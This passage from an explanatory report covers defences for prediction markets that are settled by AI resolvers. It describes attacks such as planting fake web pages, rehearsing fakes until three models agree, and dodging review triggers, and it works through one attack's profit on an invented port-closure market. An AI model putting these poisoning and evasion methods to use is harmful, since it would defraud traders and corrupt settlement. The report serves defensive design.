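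Platforms can also use logs to find contradictions between related contracts. Kota looked at 486 markets that the test data had split into more than one Yes/No question. In 67 of them, the models' confidence-weighted vote got at least one question right and at least one wrong. A platform could spot some contradictions without knowing the true answer, such as rulings that give Paris two different high temperatures for one day. It should hold both payouts until it knows which ruling is wrong.

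Whoever keeps the logs can alter them, so the operator should publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved page before the ruling, to prove that nobody changed the page afterwards.

### Making the evidence harder to fake

Exchanges can prevent some attacks by choosing better data sources before trading opens. CFTC staff expect an exchange's filing to name its sources and assess their "manipulation resistance", according to InGame. Polymarket's international exchange is outside that system.

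#### Several independent sources

If a platform requires several sources to agree, an attacker has to corrupt more than one. With three thermometers, the platform can use the median, or middle reading. Heating one sensor by 5°C would raise the average by about 1.7°C, but it couldn't raise the median above the higher of the other two readings.

Even when a contract uses the median of three sensors, tampering with one can change the outcome in a close case. If the true readings are 21.3, 21.4 and 21.6°C, the median rounds to 21°C. Heating the coolest sensor to 26°C raises the median to 21.6°C, which rounds to 22°C. Using several sources also makes the contract harder to settle if they often disagree for honest reasons, and many small facts have only one source.

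#### Averages and repeated readings

Averaging measurements over time makes a brief disturbance less useful to an attacker. A 5°C spike that lasts 12 minutes raises an hourly average by 1°C at most. To raise it by the full 5°C, the attacker would have to keep heating the sensor for an hour, which gives others five times as long to notice. If a lending program averages a token's price over a day, a manipulator has to hold the price up against sellers for much longer.

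The drawback of settling a market on an hourly average instead of the day's high is that traders are betting on a different fact. Running the model on three consecutive days also doesn't protect against a planted web page, because the page stays online and the model will find the same falsehood each time.

#### Waiting for final data

Some publishers mark their data as provisional. After the Myrnohrad edit, the Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) introduced a note that appears while map changes are under way and another that appears once they are final. A contract that pays only on a map with the second note would not pay on an unauthorised overnight edit if staff removed the edit before finalising the map.

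Traders would usually wait less than a day for a final map, but governments may revise economic figures for months, so the contract has to specify which version counts. Waiting offers little protection against an employee who can mark a false edit as final, and it can help someone who wants to suppress a true report. The bettors who threatened Emanuel Fabian wanted him to change his story after publication, and a longer wait would have given them more time to pressure him.

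### Reducing what an attack can earn

#### Payout delays

A delay between the ruling and the payout gives the losing side time to find a forgery and publishers time to correct a mistake. Holding $1 million for three days at 5% a year costs only about $410 in lost interest, although active traders may care more about missing their next bet while their money is tied up.

Kalshi can also freeze accounts. When its staff saw an online video in which a candidate for governor of California appeared to bet on the race, they immediately froze the candidate's account. On an exchange with anonymous accounts, a delay may be the only way to keep disputed money recoverable.

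An attacker can also profit before the payout. A convincing fake may raise the price of Yes from 2 cents to 80, and the attacker can then sell to somebody who believes it. To prevent this, the exchange would have to hold the proceeds of recent sales as well as payouts, which would inconvenience many honest traders. Pausing trading when the resolver publishes a draft ruling would help only if the price hadn't already moved.

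#### Bonds and challenges

A fixed bond, such as Polymarket's usual $750, deters false answers less as the amount at stake grows. Where anyone can propose answers, an attacker could submit false ones in 40 markets at once. If challengers catch 38, the attacker loses $28,500 in bonds. If the other two pay $20,000 each and the shares cost almost nothing, the attacker still makes $11,500.

Larger bonds would stop losing traders from filing objections just to delay a correct payout, but they would also exclude small traders. Someone with $500 in a market can't put up $50,000 to object to a false ruling, even with conclusive evidence. The exchange could let objectors pool their money, but losing traders could then pool theirs to delay a correct payout.

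#### Position limits

Limiting how many shares each trader can hold forces an attacker to recover the cost of the attack from fewer shares. The limit also shrinks the market for honest traders, including businesses that want to insure against a large loss. Attackers can get around it by using several accounts or by betting on the same event on another exchange. The limit therefore works best where the exchange checks identities, as Polymarket does in the United States but not on its international platform.

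### Testing and human appeals

Contests that pay outsiders to attack the resolver find weaknesses that ordinary accuracy tests miss, but a tester may earn more by keeping a successful attack secret. An attack with a 40% chance of winning $100,000 is worth $40,000 on average, so a dishonest tester has little reason to reveal it for a $10,000 reward. Larger rewards help, as does using a different model for new contracts soon after each contest, because an attack kept secret then loses much of its value.

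Failed attacks also provide only limited reassurance. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate could still be almost 1%, since an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row.

Gensyn suggests another form of audit, in which people bet on whether the resolver's decision was right. This second market could draw attention to a bad decision, but someone would still have to settle it, and the original attacker could trade in it too.

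Appeal to a human reviewer is the most flexible defence, but it is slow and expensive, and it gives attackers someone to bribe or threaten. An exchange can reduce that risk by choosing reviewers at random after an appeal opens and keeping their names secret until they rule. An attacker might then flood the system with weak appeals so that reviewers have little time for the one that matters. Charging a refundable fee for each appeal would discourage this but, like a bond, would put small traders at a disadvantage.

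### Why agreement among models is a weak alarm

Kota's rule would settle a contract automatically when three models agree with high confidence. In a test without attackers, such rulings were about 98% accurate. But all three models use the same sources, so one convincing fake can mislead all of them, and the contract would then settle on a false ruling that nobody had reviewed.

An attacker can also test drafts of a fake until one fools every model. Suppose each draft has a 10% chance of making all three models rule Yes with high confidence. With 30 independent drafts, the chance that at least one works is about 96%. The attacker discards any draft that fools only two models, because a split vote would send the case to a person. The rule therefore stops clumsy attacks but misses the most carefully prepared ones.

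Separate searches would make disagreement more informative. If each of three models has an independent 60% chance of finding the planted page, all three find it 22% of the time. One or two find it 72% of the time, and the models may then disagree because they have read different evidence. The benefit would be smaller in practice because search engines return many of the same pages.

Some attackers might want the models to disagree. A group with many UMA tokens could plant contradictory reports so that the case goes to a token vote. Escalation protects traders only if the later judge is harder to corrupt than the first.

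#### Proposed triggers for review

The triggers below are proposals, and nobody has tested them together on an AI resolver. They don't use the models' confidence. The dollar amount and the time limit are examples that a platform would have to adjust using its own records.

| Proposed trigger | Honest case that would also set it off | How an attacker could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| One account, or a linked group, could win more than $50,000 | A business buying insurance | Use accounts with no visible link |
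| Removing one source and everything based on it reverses the ruling | A fact that only one official body reports | Plant pages that seem to have separate origins |
| The deciding evidence is less than 48 hours old | Breaking news | Publish early and wait |
| The price moved sharply before any report of the event | Trading by an insider who is right | Buy slowly, or buy after a real rumour |
| Somebody posts a bond and objects | A losing trader who wants a delay | Choose a small market that few people watch |

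A platform could require review when any two triggers occur, so that most breaking news and most large traders would not prompt a review. For very large payouts, one trigger might be enough.

If a large position sends a case to a different judge, who might rule differently, the process is less neutral because the result depends partly on who has bet what. A trader could also buy shares to force a review. The platform can limit these problems by making sure that reviewers are at least as accurate as the model and cannot see any positions.

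### An invented market

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the port of Calder Bay, an invented town, closes to shipping for a full day before 1 July. An AI resolver searches the web to decide whether that happened. By late June the port has stayed open, and Yes trades at 2 cents.

An attacker can buy 200,000 Yes shares, but doing so pushes the average price up to 4 cents. For $3,000, the attacker plants three web pages that quote a false closure notice, after rehearsing until the pages fool the model. Assume that they have a 70% chance of producing a Yes ruling. By the formula *N*(*s* − *p*) − *C*, the expected profit is

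200,000 × (0.70 − 0.04) − $3,000 = $129,000.

Now the exchange makes three changes. It publishes a draft ruling and keeps trading closed for the five days before the ruling becomes final. It requires both a report of the closure and ship-tracking data showing an empty port. It also limits each trader to 20,000 shares, few enough to buy at 2 cents each.

If there is an 80% chance that holders of No shares contact the harbour office during the delay and expose the fake, the attacker's chance of success falls from 70% to 14%. If the attacker must also fake the ship-tracking data, which costs another $5,000 and works half the time, the chance falls to 7%.

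| Design | Shares, *N* | Average price, *p* | Chance of Yes, *s* | Attack cost, *C* | Expected profit | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 200,000 | 4 cents | 70% | $3,000 | $129,000 | 5.5% |
| Position limit only | 20,000 | 2 cents | 70% | $3,000 | $10,600 | 17% |
| Delay only | 200,000 | 4 cents | 14% | $3,000 | $17,000 | 5.5% |
| Delay and second source | 200,000 | 4 cents | 7% | $8,000 | −$2,000 | 8% |
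| All three | 20,000 | 2 cents | 7% | $8,000 | −$7,000 | 42% |

The delay removes most of the profit. Adding the second source makes the attack slightly unprofitable, but an attacker who could raise the chance of success from 7% to 9% would profit again. With the position limit as well, the attacker would need a 42% chance of success to profit. On its own, the limit would have to be about 4,400 shares to make the attack unprofitable, which is too small for most businesses seeking insurance.

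The limit matters even more if the attacker already owns the shares. Someone with 200,000 Yes shares that are about to become worthless has nothing more to lose on them. Even with the delay and the second source in place, the attack would earn that holder an average of 200,000 × 0.07 − $8,000, or $6,000. A holder of 20,000 shares who tried it would lose $6,600 on average.

The proposed triggers would also catch this attack in its original form, because the potential payout is $200,000, the pages that decided the outcome are new, and removing the false notice and everything that quotes it reverses the ruling. Even if three models had all answered Yes with 95% confidence, a reviewer could check whether the closure was real by calling the harbour office. A real closure would also activate the triggers, so its winners would have to wait for that call.

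Ten accounts with no visible link between them would let the attacker hold 200,000 shares again, with an expected loss of only $2,000 before the cost of setting up the accounts. None of these measures would stop a harbourmaster who bought Yes shares through a friend and then closed the port for a day. Every source would be accurate, and the resolver would be right to rule Yes.
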